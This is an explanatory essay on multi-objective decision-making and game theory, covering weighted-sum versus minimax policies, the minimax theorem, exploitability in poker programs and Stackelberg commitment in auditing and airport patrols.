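The corners of the polytope are deterministic policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows this for discounted rewards, and Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show it for long-run average costs. In Luo and Pappas's setting, policies at neighbouring corners of the underlying polytope of state-action frequencies take different actions in just one state. In their example, a sensor saves energy by sending only some of its measurements,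 and each corner is a rule for transmitting once a threshold has been crossed. In problems with many states, a change of weight may therefore alter the policy's action in only one state, and the jump is small if that state is rare, whereas the guard decides in only one state, so its whole policy changes at once.

Researchers have also built and run examples in which weighted sums miss undominated results. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) compares three decision rules, none of which beats another on every objective, and shows that weighted sums can identify only two of them. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested learning programs with 11 settings of the weights, and those that used weighted sums had trouble finding solutions where the Pareto-optimal results curve inwards. The curve was only part of the cause, because the programs also lost some solutions they had found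 during training. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated results instead of a single score, recovered most of the solutions.

A deterministic policy can sometimes get the benefits of mixing by alternating. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) adapts an example in which an agent chooses repeatedly between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that always make the same choice, taking (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal. But an agent that alternates between (3, 0) and (0, 3) does better on both objectives if the discount factor is above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating earns a total of about (15.8, 14.2), while always taking (1, 1) earns (10, 10).

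The guard could do something similar by repeatedly spending three nights at site 1 and then one night at site 2. If the timing of attacks is unrelated to this rota, the average losses are (0.75, 0.75), the same as with a random choice. But an attacker who knows the rota will hit site 1 on the fourth night and cause a loss of 3. Alternating can therefore replace randomising only when the environment does not respond to the guard's strategy.

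### Does every Pareto-optimal policy maximise a weighted sum?

Sources seem to disagree about whether varying the weights can find every Pareto-optimal outcome, even when policies can randomise. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues from convexity that linear weights can recover any Pareto-optimal point. Luo and Pappas write that trying every weight is not enough to construct the whole Pareto-optimal set.

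The claims are compatible because a point can optimise a weighted sum without being the only point that does. The mixture with losses of (0.75, 0.75) has the lowest weighted loss at *w* = 1/4, but so does every other point on the edge, including (3, 0). An algorithm that returns one answer for each weight will usually return a corner, and trying more weights doesn't help. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two scores 0.5. With any other weights, one of the actions is the only best choice, so a designer could try a million weights and see just two of the infinitely many Pareto-optimal results.

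The same confusion can arise in ethics, where a weighted sum may combine the welfare of different people. The post *total utilitarianism is fine* points out that Pareto-optimal outcomes can result from maximising a weighted sum, but that this doesn't show they must. Showing that they must requires a further assumption about how a group should treat gambles.

A designer can use weighted sums to find the corners and then mix them. Roijers and colleagues show that if a set of deterministic policies contains a best one for every weight, mixtures of its members produce all the other Pareto-optimal results. The designer should mix only neighbouring corners. A guinea pig that tosses a coin between the hay at location 1 and the carrot at location 2 averages 0.5 of each, and would do better by going to location 3 every time. Luo and Pappas prove that if lower costs always improve the designer's overall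 score, the best policy mixes no more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

The weights give the designer no reason to prefer one mixture to another, so the designer needs some other reason, and sometimes there is none. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company can send its equipment to a place with one mineral, a place with another, or a place with smaller amounts of both. If the company sells everything at market prices, the prices are the weights and the weighted sum is its income. If the third place never has the highest sum, that is because it never earns the most money. But an owner who wants to keep two sets of clients happy may still prefer the third place, and then a weighted sum doesn't correctly describe what the owner wants.

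### Scores that favour a balance

One way to describe such preferences is to score a policy by its worst objective. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, measures how far each objective falls short of the best it could be, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and tries to make the largest of them as small as possible. The guard's loss could be 0 at either site, so with weights *v* and 1 − *v* the quantity to minimise is the larger of

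*v* × (loss at site 1) and (1 − *v*) × (loss at site 2).

Among the three deterministic policies, the gate is now best when *v* is between about 0.23 and 0.53. The policy still jumps at those two values, but every Pareto-optimal policy can be reached. If the guard can mix, the best probability of guarding site 1 is 3*v*/(1 + 2*v*). Each *v* between 0 and 1 gives a different mixture, and near *v* = 0.5 a change of 0.01 moves the probability by less than one percentage point. With equal weights, the designer minimises the worse of the two losses. The robust decision problems that Grand-Clément studies work the same way, with one objective for each plausible set of transition probabilities.

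The drawback is that such a score is harder to optimise over time. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent's score is the smaller of its totals on two objectives, and its last action can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). An agent that already has (3, 3) should take (4, 4), which gives it a score of 7 instead of 3. An agent that already has (5, 0) should take (0, 5), for a score of 5 instead of 4. Because the right action depends on what the agent has earned so far, standard algorithms that look only at the current state and add up rewards step by step no longer work. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem for randomised policies by rewriting it so that the weights on the objectives adjust during training, but they leave an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open question. In the experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Tchebycheff scores found more solutions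 than weighted sums but not all of them, so a score that can pick out every solution in theory may still miss some when a program has to learn from experience.

### Smoothing the choice

A simpler remedy for the jumps is to replace the argmax with softmax, a rule that chooses better options more often without always choosing the best. It gives each option a probability proportional to exp(−loss/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature. For a guard choosing between the two sites, the probability of guarding site 1 is

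1 / (1 + exp(−(4*w* − 1)/τ)).

A low temperature makes softmax behave almost like an argmax, and a high one makes it choose almost evenly.

| *w* | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.24 | 2% | 40% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 98% | 60% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 73% |

Softmax is the mixture that maximises the expected score plus τ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The entropy term gives each weight exactly one best mixture, so by Berge's theorem the best mixture changes continuously as the weight varies, and the jump disappears.

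In a fixed environment, softmax does only slightly worse than the deterministic best response if the temperature is low. At τ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.30, softmax has an expected loss of 0.724, compared with 0.700 for always guarding site 1, and the difference never exceeds 0.03 at this temperature. At τ = 1, the guard is at site 1 on 27% of nights even when *w* is 0, which means nothing there counts. Softmax also gives some probability to options that are never best. If the guard can also wait at the gate, the guard does so about 10% of the time at τ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.25.

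Smoothing alone does not reliably protect against an attacker who knows the probabilities. At *w* = 0.25 the two scores are equal, so softmax guards each site half the time at any temperature. The losses are then (1.5, 0.5), and the attacker goes to site 1. Always guarding site 1 would have limited the loss to 1. The softmax calculation does not account for how the attacker will respond.

A designer who already knows that site 1 needs a guard 75% of the time can get that result at τ = 0.1 by setting *w* to about 0.277. But near this point, a change of 0.01 in *w* moves the probability by about 7 percentage points, and slightly more when *w* decreases. At *w* = 0.267, the guard is at site 1 only 66% of the time and the worst-case loss is 1.01, which eliminates the advantage over always guarding site 1. The mixture also depends on the units used for losses. If the designer records losses in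 hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, every loss becomes ten times as large, and softmax guards site 1 almost 100% of the time at the same weight and temperature.

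## Computing the mixture with the best guarantee

Suppose the attacker will learn how often the guard is at each site, but not where the guard is on any particular night. The guard should then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The best deterministic policy by this measure is waiting at the gate, which guarantees a loss of at most $900. Guarding site 1 three-quarters of the time and site 2 the rest guarantees an average loss of $750.

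With two objectives, a sketch is enough to find this mixture. The course notes *Decision Theory* describe drawing a 45-degree line, on which the two losses are equal, and finding the lowest point where it meets the outcome set. If the guard protects site 1 with probability *p*, the losses at sites 1 and 2 are 3(1 − *p*) and *p*, which are equal when *p* is 3/4. If *p* is higher, the attacker does more damage at site 2, and if it is lower, at site 1.

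### Solving it as a linear program

Nobody can sketch a problem with 50 sites, but a computer can solve one by linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Let *a*, *b* and *g* be the probabilities of guarding site 1, guarding site 2 and waiting at the gate, and let *v* be the loss the guard can guarantee. The program is to make *v* as small as possible subject to

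3*b* + 0.9*g* ≤ *v* (the attack comes at site 1),

*a* + 0.9*g* ≤ *v* (the attack comes at site 2),

*a* + *b* + *g* = 1, with no probability negative.

One constraint for each site is enough, because an attacker who randomizes between the sites causes an average of the two losses, which can't exceed the larger one. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets up the same program for any zero-sum game with finitely many options.

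To solve it by hand, multiply the first constraint by 1/4 and the second by 3/4, then add them. The result is

0.75*a* + 0.75*b* + 0.9*g* ≤ *v*.

Since *a* + *b* = 1 − *g*, this means *v* is at least 0.75 + 0.15*g*. No policy can guarantee less than 0.75, and a policy can reach 0.75 only if it never uses the gate. Both original constraints must then hold with equality, so *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.25.

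The multipliers 1/4 and 3/4 come from the attacker's side of the problem. Suppose the attacker goes to site 1 with probability *q* and wants to be sure of causing an average loss of at least *u*, even if the guard knows *q*. The attacker makes *u* as large as possible subject to

The constraints are *u* ≤ 1 − *q* for the guard at site 1, *u* ≤ 3*q* for the guard at site 2, and *u* ≤ 0.9 for the guard at the gate.

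As *q* rises, 1 − *q* falls and 3*q* rises, and both equal 0.75 at *q* = 1/4. The attacker can therefore be sure of causing a loss of 0.75, which is also the loss the guard can be sure of not exceeding. The attacker's program is the dual of the guard's.

The attacker goes to the more valuable site only a quarter of the time, because the guard is usually there. If the damage at site 1 rose from 3 to 9, the guard would be there 90% of the time, the attacker would go there only 10% of the time, and the guarantee would be 0.9, the same as for waiting at the gate. If the damage rose above 9, waiting at the gate every night would give the best guarantee, so the guard would have no reason to mix.

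### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 covers every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many options. In terms of the guard and the attacker, it is

smallest, over the guard's mixtures, of the largest average loss the attacker can cause = largest, over the attacker's mixtures, of the smallest average loss the guard can achieve.

The common number is the value of the game, here 0.75. Equivalently, as Lipton and Young write in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, a player who goes first and reveals a mixed strategy is at no disadvantage.

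Half of the theorem is easy to prove: if the guard can keep the average loss down to 0.75 against anyone, the attacker can't guarantee causing more than 0.75. The harder half is showing that there is no gap between the guard's best guarantee and the attacker's. The University of Warwick's *Von Neumann's Minimax theorem with proof* (2017) proves this using the shape of the outcome set. Let *V* be the smallest average loss the guard can guarantee. For any number below *V*, such as 0.5, the aim is to find a mixture that guarantees the attacker will cause an average loss above that number.

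1. Take the guard's outcome set and add every point that is worse than one of its points on either loss and no better on the other. The enlarged set, *K*, is convex because the guard can mix. It doesn't contain (0.5, 0.5), or the guard could guarantee a loss of 0.5.
2. Find the point of *K* nearest to (0.5, 0.5). It is (0.6, 0.8), which the guard gets by protecting site 1 80% of the time. The step from (0.5, 0.5) to this point is (0.1, 0.3). Neither number in the step can be negative. If one of the nearest point's losses were below 0.5, raising that loss to 0.5 would give another point of *K* that was nearer still.
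3. Draw a line through (0.6, 0.8) at right angles to the step. All of *K* lies on the line or beyond it. If *K* had a point on the near side, the points a short way from (0.6, 0.8) towards it would be nearer to (0.5, 0.5), and they would belong to *K* because *K* is convex.
4. Divide the step by the sum of its two numbers to get (1/4, 3/4), and let the attacker choose sites with these probabilities. At (0.6, 0.8) the average loss is ¼ × 0.6 + ¾ × 0.8 = 0.75. By step 3 it is at least 0.75 everywhere else in *K*, so the attacker causes more than 0.5 whatever the guard does.

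The argument works for any starting number below *V*, so the attacker's best guarantee is at least *V*. The steps are the same if the attacker has 50 options, except that the points have 50 coordinates and the line becomes a flat 49-dimensional surface.

Readers who know linear programming can use a shorter proof of the minimax theorem. By the duality theorem, a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value whenever both have feasible solutions, and the minimax theorem follows directly. According to von Stengel, when George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that the two theorems were equivalent. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem turned out to be harder, because in some cases the game Dantzig built for this purpose has a solution that gives no information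 about the linear program. Von Stengel gives a proof that avoids this problem.

Von Stengel's favourite proof of the minimax theorem is a half-page argument by Loomis. It starts with the best mixture for each side. If each side's options all do equally well against the other side's mixture, the average payoff equals both guarantees, so the guarantees are equal. Otherwise, some option does strictly worse than its owner's guarantee. Loomis deletes that option, shows that the deletion doesn't affect the result, and repeats the argument with the smaller game. In the guard's game, the proof deletes the gate first, because it loses 0.9 against the attacker's mixture and each site loses only 0.75.

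### What goes wrong without mixing

If the guard can't mix, *K* contains only the points that are at least as bad as one of (0, 1), (3, 0) and (0.9, 0.9). Its lower edge looks like a staircase, and step 3 of the proof fails.

The guard's best guarantee is now 0.9, at the gate, so we can try the proof with 0.8. The point of *K* nearest to (0.8, 0.8) is the gate, and the step towards it is (0.1, 0.1), which suggests that the attacker should visit the sites equally often. But a guard who always protects site 1 loses only 0.5 against that attacker, because the guard's point, (0, 1), is on the near side of the line. Points between (0, 1) and the gate would have been nearer to (0.8, 0.8), but they are not available.

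A guard restricted to deterministic policies can therefore guarantee only that damage won't exceed 0.9, while an attacker who mixes can guarantee causing only 0.75. If the attacker can't mix either, they can't guarantee any damage, because a guard who knows the target site will protect it. When the guarantees differ, the result depends on who finds out the other's plan first. UMBC's *Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games and Mixed Strategies* gives an example with a similar gap. With deterministic choices, one player can guarantee winning at least 2, and the other can guarantee losing at most 3. With mixing, both guarantees become 2.5.

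### The weights are the opponent's strategy

The attacker's best mixture is (1/4, 3/4). When the designer varied the weights on the two losses, the argmax policy switched from site 2 to site 1 at these same values.

A weighted loss is the average loss against an attacker who uses the weights as probabilities. The attacker wants the weights that make the loss from the guard's best response as high as possible. As weight shifts from one site to the other, the loss from guarding one site rises along a line and the loss from guarding the other falls along a line. The guard's best response gives the lower of these two losses, which is highest where the lines cross. The two sites tie at that point, and a different site is best on either side of it.

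The same holds in any zero-sum game where the best guarantee requires mixing. Against the opponent's best mixture, every option loses at least the value of the game, and the player's own best mixture loses exactly that value on average. So all the options in the player's mixture tie, each losing exactly the value.

Always guarding site 1, always guarding site 2 and every mixture of the two have the same expected loss against the opponent's mixture, so the guard can't choose between them from that mixture alone. A theorem in lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm (2015) provides a further test. If a best response to some set of weights has a loss on each objective no higher than its weighted average loss, it has the best possible guarantee, and those weights are the opponent's best mixture. The strategy with losses (0.75, 0.75) passes this test. Always guarding site 1 fails because its weighted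 average is 0.75 but it loses 1 at site 2.

Statisticians use the same ideas under different names. They call the opponent nature and the weights a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The opponent's best mixture is called the least favourable prior. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) applies these ideas to medical and social experiments that compare several treatments. Directly computing the treatment rule with the smallest worst-case regret is usually intractable, so the paper looks for the least favourable prior and has the decision-maker best-respond to it.

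Best-responding to the right weights is enough when the best response is unique. For example, the owner who divides a budget for cameras and locks between the sites has losses of 3(1 − *x*)² and *x*², where *x* is the share spent on site 1. Spending 63% on site 1 gives the best guarantee, with both losses about 0.40. This split is also the only best response at a weight of about 0.37, so an owner who knew that weight could find the split with an ordinary argmax. The guard can't do this because the best responses tie at a weight of 1/4.

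Andrew Yao used the theorem to compare algorithms. As Lipton and Young describe his game, one player picks a deterministic algorithm, the other picks an input, and the payoff is the amount of resources the algorithm uses on that input. The best randomised algorithm's expected resource use on its worst input equals the best deterministic algorithm's average resource use on the hardest random mixture of inputs. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a programmer who knows how the inputs are distributed needs no randomness.

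### How many policies to mix

A mixture with the best guarantee never needs more deterministic policies than the opponent has options. With two sites, the guard's best point lies on an edge of the outcome set, and any point on an edge is a mixture of its two ends. With three sites, it lies on a flat face, where mixing three corners is always enough to reach any point. The same pattern continues with more sites. Luo and Pappas prove the same limit for mixing policies to balance several objectives.

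In some games, the mixture with the best guarantee must include every action. Suppose a guard can protect only one of 1,000 sites at a time, and an attack on an unguarded site causes a loss of 1. Visiting all the sites equally often guarantees an average loss of 0.999. If the guard never visits one of them, the attacker can go there and cause a loss of 1. That is only 0.001 worse, which suggests that a guard who accepts a slightly worse guarantee could visit far fewer sites.

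Lipton and Young prove that this is true in general. Let *c* be the number of options the opponent has, and let ε be the error the player will accept, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Then there is a list of *k* deterministic policies, possibly with repeats, such that choosing from it with equal probabilities comes within ε of the best guarantee, as long as

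*k* ≥ ln(*c*) / (2ε²).

The guard's exact mixture is already a list of this type, with site 1 on it three times and site 2 once.

| Opponent's options | Policies needed for an exact guarantee | For an error of 10% | For an error of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 346 | 1,382 |
| 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 | 691 | 2,764 |

Squaring the number of options doubles the list's length, but halving the error quadruples it. With 1,000 options and an error of 5%, the formula gives a longer list than the exact mixture needs, so it is useful mainly in very large games.

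For the proof, suppose we draw a list of *k* policies at random from the best mixture. For any one of the opponent's options, the chance that the list's average loss exceeds the mixture's average loss by ε or more is at most exp(−2*k*ε²). If *k* is large enough, this chance is less than 1/*c*, so the expected number of options for which this happens is less than 1. There must then be some list whose average loss exceeds the mixture's by less than ε for every option.

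Ingo Althöfer found the result independently in 1994, in a form that holds for any mixture, not just the best one. The proof doesn't identify a list that works, but *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm for finding one. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that no general bound on the list's length can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. Theorists still rely on the result for games whose full mixtures are too large to write down, as in *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026).

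### When the opponent is not out to get you

The obvious objection is that the opponent may not be hostile, or may not be very skilled. Thieves who have never seen the guard's schedule might attack each site half the time. The guard's average loss against them is 1.5 − *p*, so every extra night at site 1 reduces that loss.

We can compare the risk of different policies by their exploitability, which is how far a policy's payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent best-responds to it.

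| Policy | Loss if the attacks are half and half | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard site 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Site 1 90% of the time | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Site 1 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Site 1 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wait at the gate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Always guard site 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |

The minimax mixture loses 0.75 against everyone, so it gains nothing from the thieves' ignorance. Between 75% and 100%, each 0.01 that the guard saves against the expected thieves adds 0.01 to the worst case. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far the guard trusts the forecast. If the forecast is right with probability *t* and the attacker otherwise best-responds, the expected loss is

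*t*(1.5 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)*p*.

The guard should protect site 1 with probability 75% when *t* is below ½, and always protect it when *t* is above ½. This is another weighted sum, and its solution jumps like the others. A guard who wants something in between can set a limit on the worst case and do as well as possible against the forecast within it. For example, a limit of 0.9 leads the guard to protect site 1 with probability 90%.

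Best-responding is riskiest when the opponent deviates only slightly from equilibrium. Suppose the attacker goes to site 1 on 24% of nights instead of 25%. The best response is to guard site 2 every night, which saves 0.03 on average but has an exploitability of 2.25.

### Restricted Nash response in poker

This problem also arises in poker, on a larger scale. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. A program that plays its part of an equilibrium can't lose on average in two-player poker if the players alternate positions, but it wins little from weak opponents. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling looked for a compromise in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes.

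They first tested plain best responses by watching each of seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands, building a model of it and computing a best response to the model. They then used the same models to compute a "restricted Nash response", which is the best policy against an opponent who follows the model with probability *t* and otherwise makes whatever play is most damaging. At *t* = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy, and at *t* = 1 it is a best response. The guard with the uncertain forecast faced a small version of the same problem.

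*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as solving a slightly larger game. Before play begins, a chance event decides whether the opponent must follow the model, and only the opponent learns the result. Any program that can find an equilibrium can therefore find a restricted Nash response. Johanson and colleagues computed one in less than a day on one processor, using a simplified version of the game with about 6.45 billion states.

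The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In each cell, the first number is the result against the opponent the response was built for, and the second is the average against the other seven programs in the tournament, including a near-equilibrium one. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Intended opponent | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium program |
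|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1239 | 106 / −11 | 111 / 52 | 70 / 54 |

The best responses did very well against the programs they were built for and usually lost to the others. Even A60, a failed experiment that the near-equilibrium program beat easily, beat every best response built for another program. The restricted responses, which the researchers tuned to have an exploitability of about 100, kept part of the winnings and avoided most of the losses. They still did worse than the near-equilibrium program against opponents they weren't built for, so they are worth using only if the model of the opponent has a reasonable chance of being right.

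Johanson and colleagues also varied *t* and plotted what each response won from the model against its exploitability. The curves for PsOpti4 and A80 rose steeply and then flattened, so a player near the best-response end could greatly reduce exploitability for a small loss of winnings. The guard can't do this, because the trade at the two sites is one for one throughout. A poker policy covers a huge number of situations, so it can exploit the mistakes that it can exploit with little added risk and play safely elsewhere.

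They prove that no policy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model than a restricted Nash response. This is because a policy that was better on one count and no worse on the other would have a better weighted total, which is also why optimizing a weighted sum gives Pareto-optimal results. They conclude that a player can get the best policy for any chosen limit on exploitability by varying *t*. The two-site game is an exception, because varying *t* produces 75% or 100% and finds 90% only as one of many ties at *t* = ½.

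There is also a simple limit on the risk. A restricted Nash response maximises

*t* × (gain against the model) − (1 − *t*) × (exploitability),

and an equilibrium strategy scores at least 0 on this measure. So at *t* = ½ the exploitability can't exceed the gain, and at *t* = 0.9 it can't exceed nine times the gain. These limits assume an exact solution. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) adapts the method to large games by looking only a few moves ahead. In a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, which uses six cards, its exploitability at *t* = ½ rarely reached a tenth of the gain, but it could exceed the gain when the opponent was already close to optimal.

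### Bad models and safety checks

How well a restricted Nash response performs depends on how accurately it models the opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that as *t* rose, their responses won more against the model but did markedly worse against the real opponent. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *t* made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. Records of the opponent playing itself were useless because they left out situations it avoided, and the model had to fill the gaps with a crude default. Their remedy, the data biased response, sets a separate *t* for each situation according to how much data there is about it.

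The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds a response from the deviations it has confirmed, calculates the response's exploitability exactly, and uses the response only if that exploitability is within a limit the user has set. A mistaken model can reduce the program's winnings, but it can't push expected losses beyond the limit. Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand.

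| Method | Average gain over equilibrium play (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between a best response and equilibrium play | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *t* fixed at ½ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Tossing a coin before each hand to choose between a best response and equilibrium play earned about as much as the new method but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. This is because many actions nearly tie against an opponent close to equilibrium, and a best response always takes whichever is slightly ahead. The guard had the same problem with the attacker who went to site 1 with 24% probability. In a separate comparison using perfect models, the full best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy, at 3.01. When Li and Huang removed the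 limit and set the program against an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever the program changed strategy, the program lost 1.79 chips per hand. With the limit in place, its worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063.

Measuring a policy's exploitability requires computing a best response to that policy. Playing the policy against an equilibrium strategy is a weaker test. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program to take advantage of weak opponents and uses this test to check its basic strength. In Leduc hold'em, the program came close to breaking even. The test can catch outright blunders, but an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to punish a bias. For example, a guard who never leaves site 1 also breaks even against the attacker's equilibrium mixture.

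Safe exploitation also takes time. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a shift from 10% to 28% in how often an opponent takes an action requires about 1,000 observations of the relevant situations, but 800 hands supply only tens. Their program faced 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out. It had enough evidence to exploit one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. It played the equilibrium strategy against each opponent until it had enough evidence.

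## Committing to a mixture the other side can observe

The guard and the attacker had directly opposed interests, so revealing the probabilities neither helped nor hurt the guard. When interests conflict only partly, revealing the probabilities can greatly help the player who does so.

Suppose a city hires a contractor for many jobs and can audit any of them. An audit costs the city $1,000. If the contractor cheats by using poor materials and the city doesn't audit the job, the contractor gains $1,000 and the city later spends $10,000 on repairs. If the city does audit the job, the contractor loses $4,000 and the city recovers the cost of the repairs.

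| | Contractor is honest | Contractor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | city pays 1, contractor gains 0 | city pays 1, contractor loses 4 |
| No audit | city pays 0, contractor gains 0 | city pays 10, contractor gains 1 |

If the auditor checks a job with probability *p*, cheating earns the contractor an average of (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*, and honesty earns 0. The contractor therefore cheats when *p* is below 20% and is honest when it is higher. Auditing every job costs the city 1 per job, and never auditing costs it 10.

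Suppose first that the two sides decide at the same time, with no announcement. As in matching pennies, no pair of deterministic choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of jobs and the contractor cheats on 10%, and each rate makes the other side indifferent between its options. Skipping an audit costs the city an average of 10% × 10 = 1, the same as doing one. The city therefore pays an average of 1 per job, as it would if it audited every job.

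Suppose the auditor announces an audit rate of 21% and the contractor believes it. Cheating would now lose the contractor 0.05 per job, so the contractor stops, and the city pays only the audit cost of 0.21 per job. The table compares this contractor with one who cheats on 20% of jobs whatever the auditor does.

| Audit rate | City's cost, fixed contractor | City's cost, responding contractor |
|---|---|---|
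| 0% | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 9.10 |
| 19% | 1.81 | 8.29 |
| 21% | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Against the fixed contractor, a mixture only averages the costs of the two extremes. Against the responding contractor, auditing 21% of jobs costs far less than 8.11, the weighted average of the extremes of 10 and 1, because the contractor also stops cheating on the 79% of jobs that nobody checks. The contractor's best response is an argmax, which switches all at once at an audit rate of 20%, so the auditor needs to be only slightly above that rate.

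The auditor also has to commit, which means fixing a policy that the contractor can observe before acting. Committing to audit every job costs 1, as does mixing without commitment, but committing to a mixture costs about 0.2. Without commitment there must be some cheating, since an auditor who expected none would stop auditing. If the city raised the contractor's penalty from 4 to 9, any audit rate above 10% would keep the contractor honest, and a committed auditor's cost would fall to about 0.1. An uncommitted auditor's cost would stay at 1, because audits would fall to 10% of jobs while cheating stayed at 10%.

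### Finding the best commitment

Game theorists call this arrangement, in which a leader commits and a follower reacts, a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a general method for finding the leader's best mixture. For each of the follower's actions, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. The leader then picks the best of these mixtures.

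The audit game needs two programs:

- **Contractor is honest:** make *p* as small as possible subject to 1 − 5*p* ≤ 0. The answer is *p* = 20%, which costs 0.2.
- **Contractor cheats:** make 10 − 9*p* as small as possible subject to 1 − 5*p* ≥ 0. The answer is again *p* = 20%, but it costs 8.2.

Both programs choose the same rate, and the outcome depends on what the contractor does when indifferent. Researchers usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Lecture notes from Columbia University give an inspection game in which the opposite assumption leaves the inspector with no best policy, for the same reason as in Salas's leader-follower example. In practice, an auditor adds a small margin to the rate.

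Commitment can benefit even a leader who has an action that is best whatever the follower does. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, the leader's first action always earns 1 more than the second. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader's second action | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

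If the leader and follower move simultaneously, each takes the first action and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits to the second action, the follower also takes the second action and the leader earns 3. Committing to an even mixture of the two actions makes the follower indifferent, and the leader earns 3.5 if the follower then takes the second action. Commitment alone therefore provides 1 of the 1.5 gain, and mixing adds the other 0.5. Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in writing that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of this gain.

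Committing to a deterministic policy can also be disastrous, as in rock, paper, scissors. A leader who can mix is safer. According to *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. This is partly because the leader can always commit to the mixture from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is already a best response to it. The result compares sets because some followers are indifferent whatever the leader does and may break the tie either way.

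The result extends to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random, tells each side only its own, and neither side gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, gave an easy proof by merging the separate linear programs into one. The merged program finds the leader's best lottery over pairs of actions, requiring only that the follower be willing to obey. A correlated equilibrium also requires the leader to be willing to obey, and dropping that requirement can't make the leader's best result worse.

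All this assumes that the leader knows what the follower wants. Suppose a few contractors would gain 4 from cheating instead of 1, so that they stay honest only at audit rates above 50%, and the auditor can't tell which contractors they are. A rate of 50% stops all cheating and costs 0.5 a job, while a rate of 20% costs 0.2 plus 8 times the share of these contractors. The lower rate is therefore better if their share is below 3.75%. Problems with several types of follower are called Bayesian Stackelberg games, and they grow quickly with the number of types. With 10 types and two actions each, there are 1,024 possible combined responses, and the basic method solves a linear program for each.

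### Airport patrols and air marshals

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and send dog teams around its eight terminals. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes the design. Police experts estimate what each outcome at each target is worth to the police and to several types of attacker. The program then solves the Bayesian Stackelberg game and draws a schedule from the resulting mixture.

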